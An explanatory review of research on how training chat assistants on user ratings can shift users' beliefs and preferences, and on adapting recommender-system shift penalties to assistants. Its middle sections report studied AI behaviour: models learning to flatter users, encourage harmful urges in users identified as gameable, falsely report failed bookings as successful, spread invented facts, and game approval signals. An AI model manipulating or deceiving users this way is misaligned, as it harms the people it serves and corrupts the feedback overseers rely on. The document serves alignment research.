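# Estimating and penalizing the belief and preference shifts that chat assistants cause in their users

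## Why would training a chat assistant change what its users believe or want?

A chat assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that converses in text. People ask it factual questions, seek its advice and often tell it their private troubles. After first training a language model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on judgments of its replies, so that it produces more replies like those that scored well. Some of these judgments come from users, and by the time they rate a reply, it has begun to affect them. If certain effects on users go with better ratings, training will tend to produce more of those effects, whether or not anyone wanted them. Researchers have begun to ask how large such effects are, whether developers could predict them, and whether training could penalize them.

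A belief is something a person takes to be true, and a preference is something a person wants, or wants more than an alternative. A user who asks an assistant about a sleeping aid and ends up thinking it is safe to take every night has changed a belief, and a doctor could tell her whether the new belief is right. A user who starts planning a holiday wanting a week on the beach and ends the chat wanting to walk in the mountains has changed a preference, and there is no comparable authority to consult about whether the new preference is right.

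The assistant may not have caused either change. The holiday planner may have seen a friend's photographs of the Alps and might have dropped the beach without the chat. The term *induced shift* covers only the part of a change in someone's beliefs or preferences that an AI system's behaviour caused, so a large change can include no induced shift. An induced shift can also occur when a person's view stays the same. If an assistant reassures someone who was about to have second thoughts about a quarrel, she may keep a view that she would otherwise have changed.

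Users often want an assistant to change their beliefs, as when they ask what time a museum closes. The difficulty is identifying the unwelcome changes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to think the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or, without misrepresenting the facts, it might press the view that economic needs outrank protection. An evaluator can check the first belief against facts about the forest. For the second, the paper's test is whether the judgment is authentic to the person's own values, which is much harder to establish from outside.

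### How ratings become behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this in two stages. It first trains the model to imitate good replies written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

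Users rate far too few messages to score every reply the assistant tries during training, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating a reply would get. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Meta's own chatbot, where users could leave a heart on a message and did so about once per thousand messages. The researchers collected a million examples, oversampling messages with hearts until they made up a tenth of the set. They used these to train a small language model to estimate the probability of a heart from the reply, the prompt and up to ten earlier turns. The main model then wrote four replies at a time and was trained on the one that scored best. The training also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on hearts was 0,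 0.1 or 0.3.

A model that chases a predicted rating too hard can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually add a term that keeps the new model close to the old one. In its standard form, training looks for the model π that maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is the conversation so far, y is a reply, r is the reward, and π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities of that reply under the new and the old model. (Researchers call π the policy, the rule by which a system chooses its output; for a chat assistant the policy is the language model itself.) Averaged over the new model's replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets its price. A reply that has become twice as likely costs 0.69β. The cost depends on the two models' probabilities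 and on nothing else. Two replies whose probabilities have risen by the same factor cost the same, even if one is a pleasantry and the other would persuade the reader of something false.

### The influenced rater

Let s be what a user believes and wants before a reply, and s′ what they believe and want after reading it. The rating depends on both the reply and s′, because the user gives it after reading the reply. Training can therefore raise the rating by finding replies that serve the user better, or by finding replies that lead to an s′ in which the user rates more generously. The score doesn't show which of these happened. The second can happen without the model planning to influence anyone, as long as such replies sometimes appear among the samples and score well.

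Experiments with real people partly support this. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with and flatter the user, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight turns, either with a sycophantic assistant or with one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the sycophantic assistant were about 25% surer afterward that they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They do not seem to have noticed the flattery, since they judged both kinds of assistant objective at the same rate, according to Stanford's summary of the work (2026). We can't tell from this design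 whether people gave the higher ratings because their view of the quarrel had changed or simply because they enjoy agreement. The incentive is much the same either way, because the sycophantic replies get the higher ratings. A more important limitation is that the study had no neutral assistant, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the disapproval.

Ratings from everyday use also seem to favour influence on users, except when users notice and regret it before rating. Sharma and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations in which users appeared to have taken on false beliefs had a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was much smaller when users had acted on the assistant's words against their own values, which the researchers attribute to the regret that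 many of those users expressed. These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

How much of this reaches a trained model depends on the reward. The same authors wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to get a model to, say, make a value judgment on the user's behalf, and used a standard Anthropic reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to pick the best of up to 32 replies. This didn't change the rate of such replies much. Training on raw user approval looks more dangerous than training on a reward model like this one.

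### An early demonstration

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained on that target directly. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and had it talk to language models prompted to play users. A third model generated about 128,000 opening situations covering four kinds of use. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns directly from examples labelled good or bad, without a separate reward model. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

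Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like chats, where users described an urge to drink, steal or gamble and rated encouragement highly, the model learned to encourage them. In one transcript it praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from the pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. In political chats it agreed with users' views, however extreme. In a booking task, the tool always returned an error that users could not see, and the model learned to report success or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In the last setting, users were hesitating over a first harmful step, such as trying cigarettes. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users then went ahead.

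Only some of these cases involve an induced shift. The booking user acquires a false belief and the hesitant smoker makes a different decision, but the political user keeps the opinion they arrived with, which the reply only echoes. The paper calls its findings "feedback gaming" and reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in users, such as changes in their preferences. Its experiment shows that training on ratings can teach a model to influence the rater, but it does not measure how much anyone's beliefs or preferences changed.

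Its most striking result is that the model learned to target harmful replies at the users who would approve of them. In the therapy setting, the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and gave the model a short profile of each user. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while advising the other 98% properly. It learned to distinguish the groups even when the profiles did not mention gullibility and differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. When there were no profiles and the opening messages were identical, the model had to tell users apart by their answers during the conversation. It did so imperfectly, and 75% of conversations with gameable users turned harmful, compared with 20% of the others. Paid annotators are a safer source of ratings in this one respect,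 because the model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

The paper tested two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. The second was a veto, in which another language model, the judge, read each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training. The four versions of the veto used a plain instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Vetoing often helped, but no version worked best in every setting, and in the booking task it backfired. The model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of them instead. The judge mostly allowed this, although its instructions stated that users could not see the tool's errors. In the therapy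 and political settings, the judge removed most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned the harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests would not have revealed the problem, because the trained models scored about as well as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not eliminate the behaviour.

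The study is best read as proof that the effect can happen. The researchers acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for people who take up a harmful habit to be pleased with the result. No real users took part. The models were small even for 2024, though the effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Attempts to train over conversations of up to ten steps were unstable, so the study provides little evidence about slow influence.

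### What later work found

A milder case occurred in a real product within months. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, nobody can say how much the new reward contributed. As in the simulation, the tests before release looked good. Users in a trial liked the update, and only some expert testers felt that something was off.

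At Meta, Han and colleagues compared their versions on live users. The version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also overused goodbyes. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to earn a heart, and their share rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, with a farewell at every turn in some cases. This kind of gaming is fairly innocent, but it confirms that optimizing for real users' reactions exploits quirks in how they react. The study did not measure what users came to believe.

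*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied audiences instead of single users. Two models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated personas chose between two versions of each text, and the models trained on the version most personas preferred. In one variant, the models also learned to predict what the personas thought of the texts. Misbehaviour, as judged by another language model, increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

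The headline 188.6% rise in disinformation was an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% in the share of Qwen's social media posts with invented facts. After training, the audience preferred Qwen's posts to the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons. Llama also gained approval in that task, but its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. In sales, Qwen misdescribed products more often after training but gained almost no approval. So approval and falsehood are linked, but only loosely. The gain in approval carried over to people in the one case checked, where human participants chose the trained Llama's sales texts over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

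The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried all relied on judging the text of a reply, and the booking task showed that a harmless-looking reply can pass these checks and still steer the reader. Another approach is to predict how a model's replies will affect its users and lower its reward when the predicted effect is unwanted. A term in the training objective that does this is a *shift penalty*. Researchers have built one in simulation for recommender systems, which pick items from a catalogue, and others have proposed formal objectives for people whose preferences change. A chat assistant, however, writes free text on any subject to people whose opinions are hard to infer. Can anyone estimate the shift it will cause before it is deployed, accurately enough to penalize it during training?

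## How do recommender researchers estimate and penalize preference shift?

A recommender system for films, songs or news stories learns from what people choose. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worked out how to predict, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change its users' preferences, and how to train it to avoid changes its designers don't trust.

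Designers usually train recommenders to maximize engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. Some tastes yield more engagement than others, perhaps because the catalogue has more items that suit them, or because people with strong tastes click more. A myopic recommender, which maximizes engagement only at the next step, can shift tastes by accident. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to maximize engagement over many steps has an incentive to shift them, because losing some clicks now can be outweighed by the user clicking more later.

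### Preferences, items and choices

The method represents a user's preferences at time step t as a vector u_t, which is a list of numbers, and each item as a vector x of the same length. Engagement is their dot product, u_t · x, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

In their conference slides, Carroll and colleagues use preferences for dry journalism and sensationalized news as an example. If the first number stands for dry journalism and the second for sensational news, a reader with u = (0.8, 0.6) likes both and slightly prefers the dry kind. This reader's engagement is 0.8 with a purely dry story, (1, 0), and 0.6 with a purely sensational one, (0, 1).

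At each step the recommender shows a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one item. The recommender's policy maps all the slates and choices so far to the next slate. The recommender observes neither u_t nor the rest of the user's internal state, z_t, which covers everything else that affects how her preferences will develop, such as what she expects the feed to show her. The internal state changes from step to step, partly in response to the slate.

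A *choice model* is an assumed formula that links these hidden preferences to the visible choices. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit model:

P(x | s, u) = exp(β u·x) / Σ exp(β u·x′)

Here s is the slate, the sum runs over all items x′ in it, and β sets how closely choices follow preferences. When β is 0, the user picks at random. If the slate holds one dry and one sensational story, the reader above picks the dry one 55% of the time when β is 1 and 69% of the time when β is 4. The formula needs a known set of options, and a chat assistant's free-text reply does not provide one.

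The method assumes that the choice model is known. The researchers argue that without an assumption like this, it is too hard to infer preferences from choices while also learning how preferences change. The Baum–Welch algorithm can learn both together, but only if the internal state changes linearly and has a known number of dimensions, and they expect neither to be true of people. They add that earlier studies of preference shift made a stronger assumption, that the entire rule by which preferences change is known.

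### Predicting preferences under a new recommender

The next step is to train a user model on records of slates and choices. The researchers use a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chat assistants. From a user's history up to step t, it outputs a probability distribution over her preferences at step t+1. The choice model then converts this distribution into a probability for each item on the next slate:

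P(x_{t+1} | history, s_{t+1}) = Σ_u P(x_{t+1} | s_{t+1}, u) · P(u_{t+1} = u | history)

Training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the items users actually picked, so it doesn't require data on what their preferences were. Suppose the network assigns equal probability to the reader's preferences still being (0.8, 0.6) and to their having moved to (0.28, 0.96). With β at 4, she would pick the dry story 69% of the time in the first case and 6% in the second, so the network predicts a 38% chance that she picks it. If she does, training moves the estimate for readers with her history towards (0.8, 0.6).

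The researchers use this model to simulate the effect of a recommender that nobody has deployed. The new policy chooses a slate, and the program draws a simulated choice from the predicted probabilities. It adds both to the history as if they had really happened, estimates the preferences again and repeats. Averaging over many runs gives the predicted distribution of preferences at each future step. These predictions could be wrong if the new policy leads users into histories unlike any in the records, but the researchers hope that real platforms have records from many different policies.

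Researchers also need to know what a user would have come to want if she had used a different recommender from the start, which no record contains. They train another network to infer her initial preferences from her later choices, then start a version of the user model from that estimate and run it forward under the other recommender. This method loses some information because it recovers only her initial preferences and not her whole internal state.

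### Scoring a shift

Bad preference shifts are hard to define, so Carroll and colleagues instead name some *safe shifts*, which they trust, and penalize departures from them. This approach is deliberately cautious, so it will also penalize some harmless changes left off the list.

Recommender researchers have proposed two kinds of safe preference shift. In the simpler one, the user keeps her initial preferences, u₀. The researchers call this very crude, because tastes also change without a recommender and a system that keeps them fixed would be undesirable. The alternative is the "natural" shift, which would ideally be how her preferences would develop if she could see and digest the whole catalogue. Nobody can do that, so there is no data on it. The researchers instead use the preferences she would develop with a recommender that picks items at random, written u_t^rnd. A random recommender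 still influences her, but its choices don't serve any goal.

The distance between the shift under a policy π and a safe shift is

D(u^π, u^safe) = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t^π − x_t · u_t^safe ]

where x_t is the item the user picks under π and E is the average over possible outcomes. D measures how much better the recommended items suit the person she has become than the person she would have been. Training then maximizes total engagement minus ν₁ times the distance from the initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from the natural ones. (One line of the published pseudocode adds D to the reward, presumably by mistake.) Since D itself contains engagement, the terms can be collected. As long as ν₁ and ν₂ add up to less than 1, this is the same as maximizing

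Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t^π + ν₁′ x_t · u₀ + ν₂′ x_t · u_t^rnd ]

with new weights ν₁′ and ν₂′. The recommender now has to choose items that score well by the user's current, initial and natural preferences together. The experiments gave all three equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third.

Suppose one policy pushes sensational news until the reader's preferences are (0.28, 0.96), and she picks a sensational story. A more restrained policy leaves her at (0.8, 0.6), and she picks a dry one. A random recommender would have taken her to (0.96, 0.28).

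| Engagement of the chosen story | Pushing policy | Restrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| By initial preferences | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| By natural preferences | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Sum | 1.84 | 2.56 |

The pushing policy scores higher on engagement alone, but the restrained policy scores higher on the sum. The pushing policy's distances are 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36 from the initial preferences and 0.96 − 0.28 = 0.68 from the natural ones. Unlike an ordinary distance, this measure can be negative, and the restrained policy's distance of −0.16 from the natural preferences gives it a small bonus.

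D can also be zero when preferences have changed. For example, the reader might move from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8), so that she now prefers sensational news, while the recommender shows her stories that mix the two kinds equally. These stories suit her old and new preferences equally well, so D is zero. The penalty falls on items that fit only the new taste. The researchers note that other measures of distance could easily replace D.

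*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same lead author, describes a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that maximizes value by his initial preferences will push him into poetry, which will change what he wants, and then keep him there even though he is unhappy. Scoring by natural preferences has the same flaw, because he would have kept his ambition without the system.

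Another objection to the random baseline is that some users like the way recommended content changes their tastes. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a designer cannot separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones without learning what users want their preferences to be. If a listener uses a music service to acquire a taste for jazz, the baseline would count that change as a problem if random songs would not have caused it.

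### The simulated test

To check their preference estimates, the researchers simulated users whose true preferences they knew. In the simulation, preferences and items are points on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. Users start near 130°. Their choices follow the logit model, with a higher β making them more predictable. β varies around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Users who choose more predictably yield more engagement, so the recommender has an incentive to move them to 270°.

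The rule for changing the simulated users' preferences comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. At each step, the users tend to adopt preferences they expect to be rewarding, though they give 90% of the weight to their current ones. They expect future slates to resemble the most common items on the present slate, so a feed full of one kind of item shifts their preferences towards it.

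The records consisted of 10,000 ten-step trajectories, 7,500 of which were used to train the user model. In half the trajectories, the recommender picked at random from slates that each concentrated on one region of the circle. In the other half, it showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time. The recommenders under test chose among six slate distributions and learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each training run took less than half an hour on a laptop.

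The user model predicted the next preferences on trajectories held back from training about as well as an exact calculation that used the true rule for how preferences change. It also reproduced the general drift in the preferences of 1,000 users under a random recommender, a policy that was not in the records. This was an easy test because half of the records came from a nearly random recommender. The model was somewhat worse at predicting what particular users would have wanted under the random recommender.

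The researchers first trained recommenders directly on the programmed users, which they call oracle training, to test the penalty separately from errors in the user model. They then trained others inside the learned user model, as a company would have to do to avoid experimenting on its customers. The table gives both sets of results, scored with the true rule of change and averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

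| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty, oracle training | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalty, oracle training | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, no penalty, oracle training | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| RL, penalty, oracle training | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| RL, no penalty, trained in user model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
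| RL, penalty, trained in user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without a penalty, the RL recommender pushed users into one region of the circle, away from where they would have drifted naturally. It got the most engagement, 7.49, but its items had no value under users' initial preferences and negative value under their natural preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, the RL recommender scored far better on both safe-shift measures, but its engagement fell about 30%, to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slightly lower engagement, but it is a large drop for a business that depends on engagement.

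The penalized recommenders got higher sums partly because they were trained to maximize that sum. The researchers' plots of the true preferences are better evidence. They show that users of the penalized RL recommender stayed closer to both their initial and their natural preferences.

The learned user model was good enough to train a recommender in, which is the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to apply the method to chat assistants. The penalized recommender trained in this model scored 15.52 with the programmed users, close to the 16.05 from oracle training. Without the penalty, the recommender trained in the model scored only 3.36.

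The user model was less reliable for measuring harm. Scored with the model, the unpenalized recommender trained inside it got a sum of 7.17 instead of the true 3.36, and a natural-preference score of 1.48 instead of −1.83. The model understated the damage of the worst policy, perhaps because that policy led users into histories that were rare in the records. It still ranked both penalized RL recommenders above both unpenalized ones, though it reversed the order of the two penalized ones. A designer could use estimates of this quality to choose between very different recommenders, but would be unwise to approve one because its estimated shift fell below a fixed limit.

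The researchers also tested the user model with an incorrect choice model. When they gave it wrong values of β around the circle, its predictions of preferences remained close to the exact calculation, though larger errors in β made the results worse. Better choice models also led to better predictions of users' choices. A company can check those predictions against its own records, so designers could use them to compare candidate formulas. This check is limited because different beliefs about someone's preferences can imply exactly the same choices. The researchers also kept the logit formula throughout, so their test provides little evidence about people who choose in some other way, such as out of habit.

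The biggest limitation is that no real users took part, and Carroll and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the same results with real people. Real preferences also change through beliefs about the world, and capturing this might take much more, and more varied, data. The researchers chose a setting that rewards manipulation, which other platforms may not do. They also define "preferences" as whatever explains a person's next choice, so someone who keeps clicking on gossip but wishes she read less of it would count as preferring gossip.

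### Later work with real data

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu et al., 2022) came closest to a test on real data, by fitting simulated users to records of real behaviour. One experiment used 35,000 search queries, each with ten candidate documents, and showed the simulated users five documents at a time. Ordering the documents to attract the most clicks, instead of by the users' initial preferences, raised the click rate from 19.6% to 23.2% and reduced the share of clicks that went to users' initial favourites from 84% to 55%.

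Another experiment, by Zhu and colleagues, used records from games by the Chinese company NetEase and followed users over several rounds. They compared each user's ranked favourites before and after, on a scale from 0 for identical lists to 1 for entirely different ones. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks produced a shift of 0.77, while one that always followed users' initial preferences produced 0.65. Most of the change would therefore have occurred without any attempt to maximize clicks, which makes the raw figure a poor measure of induced shift. The researchers subtract the 0.65 from the raw figure in some of their plots.

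They conclude that recommenders can manipulate real users, but their evidence supports a weaker claim because the users in these experiments were models built from real records. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) also objects that they treat any significant change of preference as manipulation. Zhu and colleagues recommend that future systems limit the shift during training, but they only measured it.

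Others have applied separate parts of the method to real data. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) fits a choice model to viewing on Netflix and estimates that switching to random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%. A large service can thus estimate a random baseline, though the study compares what people watch, not what they come to like. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) tracks changing tastes in a dataset of books to keep recommendations up to date, but does not penalize changes that the recommender causes. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses public ratings of books on Amazon to measure "Barrier-to-Exit", its term for how much effort it takes users to show the recommender that their preferences have changed.

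Nobody appears to have trained a recommender with the full penalty and tried it on real people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives some reasons such tests are scarce. Almost all popular platforms keep their algorithms secret, and they have little to gain from publishing evidence that their own systems manipulate users. Even researchers with access would have to argue about whether a given shift was harmful.

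The size of the problem in practice is also uncertain. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) observes that earlier algorithms that learn changing preferences from data make recommendations more effective, but that the effect of the recommendations on those preferences remains unclear. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, still describes the findings on short-term effects as mixed. Clementson argues that ranked feeds also affect users indirectly, because people who post learn from them what spreads, which gradually changes what there is to read. Carroll and colleagues' simulation could not show this effect, because its catalogue never changes.

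## Which parts of that method have no counterpart in open conversation?

To add a shift penalty to a chat assistant's training, a developer would subtract one more term from the usual objective. Training would then look for the policy π that maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − λ · S(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

As before, r is the reward for reply y in conversation x, and the last term is the KL term that keeps the new model close to the old one. A user model predicts the user's view after the reply, say on a scale from 0 to 100, and S, the predicted excess shift, is the distance between this prediction and the baseline. The weight λ sets how much each point of excess shift reduces the reward. Because S is measured from the baseline and not from the user's starting view, it is also positive when a reply keeps someone in an opinion she would otherwise have dropped.

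No published experiment appears to have trained a chat assistant on this full objective, but an invented example shows how it would work. A woman asks about a proposed congestion charge, and the baseline predicts that her support for it would end at 52 points. Reply A is a rousing case for the charge. It earns a reward of 0.80 and would bring her support to 61, an excess shift of 9 points. Reply B explains who would pay and how much. It earns a reward of 0.70 and would bring her support to 53, an excess shift of 1 point. Suppose the KL term is the same for both replies.

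Without a penalty, training favours A. It favours B once the penalty weight λ exceeds 0.10 / 8 = 0.0125. At λ = 0.02, A scores 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62 and B scores 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68. But if the user model under-predicts A's shift by more than 3 points, training favours A again. For example, an under-prediction of 5 points raises A's score to 0.72.

That leaves little room for error. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 language models to persuade British adults on political issues. The leading commercial models moved people's agreement by roughly 9 to 12 points relative to a control group, so a 3-point error is a quarter to a third of the effect of deliberate persuasion. A developer could allow for such errors by raising the weight. If A's excess is predicted at 4 points, B again scores higher than A when the weight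 is above about 0.033. But at that weight, a reply that corrected a misconception by 20 points would lose 0.67 of its reward, unless the baseline already allowed for the correction.

Two early posts on an online forum about AI safety discussed extending the recommender penalty to systems that learn from human feedback. The idea was to train a model of how people's preferences or beliefs change, then penalize the system for causing shifts unlike those a safe policy would cause. One post gave the example of a cooking robot that avoids baking cakes by persuading its owner to order toast. It also noted that for many tasks nobody knows what the safe policy would be, and that the penalty would count against a robot for serving an exotic dish that its owner doubted but ended up loving. The other post set the approach aside on the grounds that data on how people change their minds probably doesn't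 exist for many kinds of belief. Missing data is one of several obstacles to applying the recommender method to a chat assistant.

### Replies instead of items

The recommender method needs a known vector for every item. An assistant's replies don't exist until it writes them, so nobody can list them and give them vectors in advance.

Researchers who adapt language models to individual users have a partial substitute. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a neural network that turns any prompt and reply into a short list of numbers, φ(x, y). Each user i has a list of weights, w_i, and the user's reward for a reply is

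r_i(x, y) = w_i · φ(x, y)

This is the same dot product the recommender uses, with learned features in place of an item's coordinates, and it can score a new reply. However, the network learns its features from people's preferences between replies, so they capture what people like in a reply. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives conciseness and formality as examples. Someone who likes short, informal answers will probably still like them after an assistant has changed her mind about vaccines, so her weights would show no shift. The weights are also fixed for each user, whereas the recommender method needs preferences that change at every step.

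A map of beliefs would be closer to what the penalty requires. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, built one from Debate.org, where 40,280 users had taken sides on 59,986 debate titles. They turned each vote into a statement of agreement or disagreement, then trained a language model to place statements close together when the same people tended to hold both. Each statement became a point in a 768-dimensional space, and each user's position was the average of their statements' points. The researchers predicted a user's vote in a new debate by choosing whichever of the two opposing statements lay closer to that user.

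The prediction was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more popular side. It was more accurate on religion and philosophy than on sports and games, and for users with long voting histories. This accuracy is far too low to detect a shift of a few points. Averaging a user's beliefs also hides change. If a user with 50 recorded beliefs reverses one, her position moves by only a fiftieth of the distance between the two opposing statements. The researchers add that their data come mostly from the United States and that they did not study how the map changes over time.

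### What a message reveals

A recommender can infer a user's preferences from a click because the choice model gives the probability of choosing each item on the slate under any given preferences. A chat user who types "thanks, that makes sense" hasn't picked from a list. She may agree, be polite, or want to get back to work.

A developer can recreate a slate by showing the user two replies and asking which is better. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses the standard formula for such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

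P(user prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the user's rewards for the two replies. The recommender's logit formula reduces to this one when a slate has two items. So chat has a choice model, but it applies only when the user compares replies, and it measures her taste in replies, not her views. For example, two people who disagree about nuclear power may both choose the clearer explanation.

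Another substitute is to have a language model judge how likely a message would be if the user held a given belief. *AutoToM* (2025), a system for inferring what people think, includes prompts that state a person's belief and goal, then ask whether a particular utterance is likely. Bayes' rule can turn such judgments into an estimate of the belief. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% estimate that a user believes a sleeping aid is safe to take every night. If the user would write "great, thanks" 60% of the time when she believes it and 50% of the time when she doesn't, that message raises the estimate only to about 55%. Most everyday messages are probably about this uninformative.

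The prompts also contain assumptions about people. In one, an utterance from someone who wants to help others counts as likely only if it strictly reflects what they believe. In another, a belief that conflicts with what the person has just observed counts as very unlikely. These rules make sense for a story in which someone opens a cupboard and finds it empty. In a chat, if the "observation" is the assistant's reply, the second rule would assume that users believe whatever they read, when the developer wants to find out whether they do.

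Carroll and colleagues mention that the method could avoid needing a choice model by predicting and scoring behaviour alone, but they note that it would then no longer estimate the underlying preferences. For an assistant, this would mean predicting what users will write or do next, without claiming anything about what they think.

The remaining option is pre–post elicitation, in which researchers ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation and take the difference. This avoids having to guess people's views from their messages, though the opinions they state are noisy. The questions also interrupt the conversation, so in practice the method requires paid participants. It measures only the opinions that researchers thought to ask about.

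### Which beliefs to track

The recommender's preference vector includes a score for every item in the catalogue, so the penalty can cover them all. No such list exists for beliefs. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues covered 707 political issues, an unusually broad range, but each conversation was about one issue, and participants rated statements about that issue alone. The study would have missed any changes in their other opinions.

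Persuasion about one topic can change beliefs about another. In *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, people's estimates of how well a vaccine worked changed even when they had received no information about that vaccine. The researchers suggest that information about other vaccines affected these estimates. A penalty based on attitudes could also miss an assistant that gets people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and their effects on attitudes did not match their effects on behaviour. Prompting the models to supply information changed attitudes more than other prompts did, but it had no such advantage in changing actions.

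Training could make these gaps worse by rewarding whatever influence the list leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a system whose objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the system can get more of one attribute by giving up some of another. They prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective, so it would not have finished optimizing.

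For a shift penalty, the missing attributes would be the accuracy or independence of beliefs that nobody tracks. An assistant penalized for changing a user's view of a sleeping aid's safety might leave that view alone but lead her to think that doctors exaggerate risks in general. The model in Williams and colleagues' booking task made a similar switch when a veto stopped it from lying.

The theorem describes an extreme case. It assumes that improving one attribute can always come at the expense of another and that optimization runs to the end, whereas developers stop training early and use the KL term to limit how far the model changes. Beliefs are also connected, so a penalty on changing one may discourage changes to related beliefs. In the researchers' example of a content feed with four attributes, optimizing two of them raised overall value at first and lowered it only later. This is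 more worrying for testers, because an incomplete list could look adequate in a short trial.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, people can avoid the loss by revising the objective at regular intervals. A developer could do this by changing the tracked beliefs between rounds of training, but would need new measurements each time. One of the forum posts proposed a more open-ended method, training a model to summarize how an argument is intended to change the reader's beliefs and having a person judge the summary without reading the argument. The author estimated that this would roughly double the human time needed. The method also assumes the influence is intended, but training on ratings can produce influence that nobody planned.

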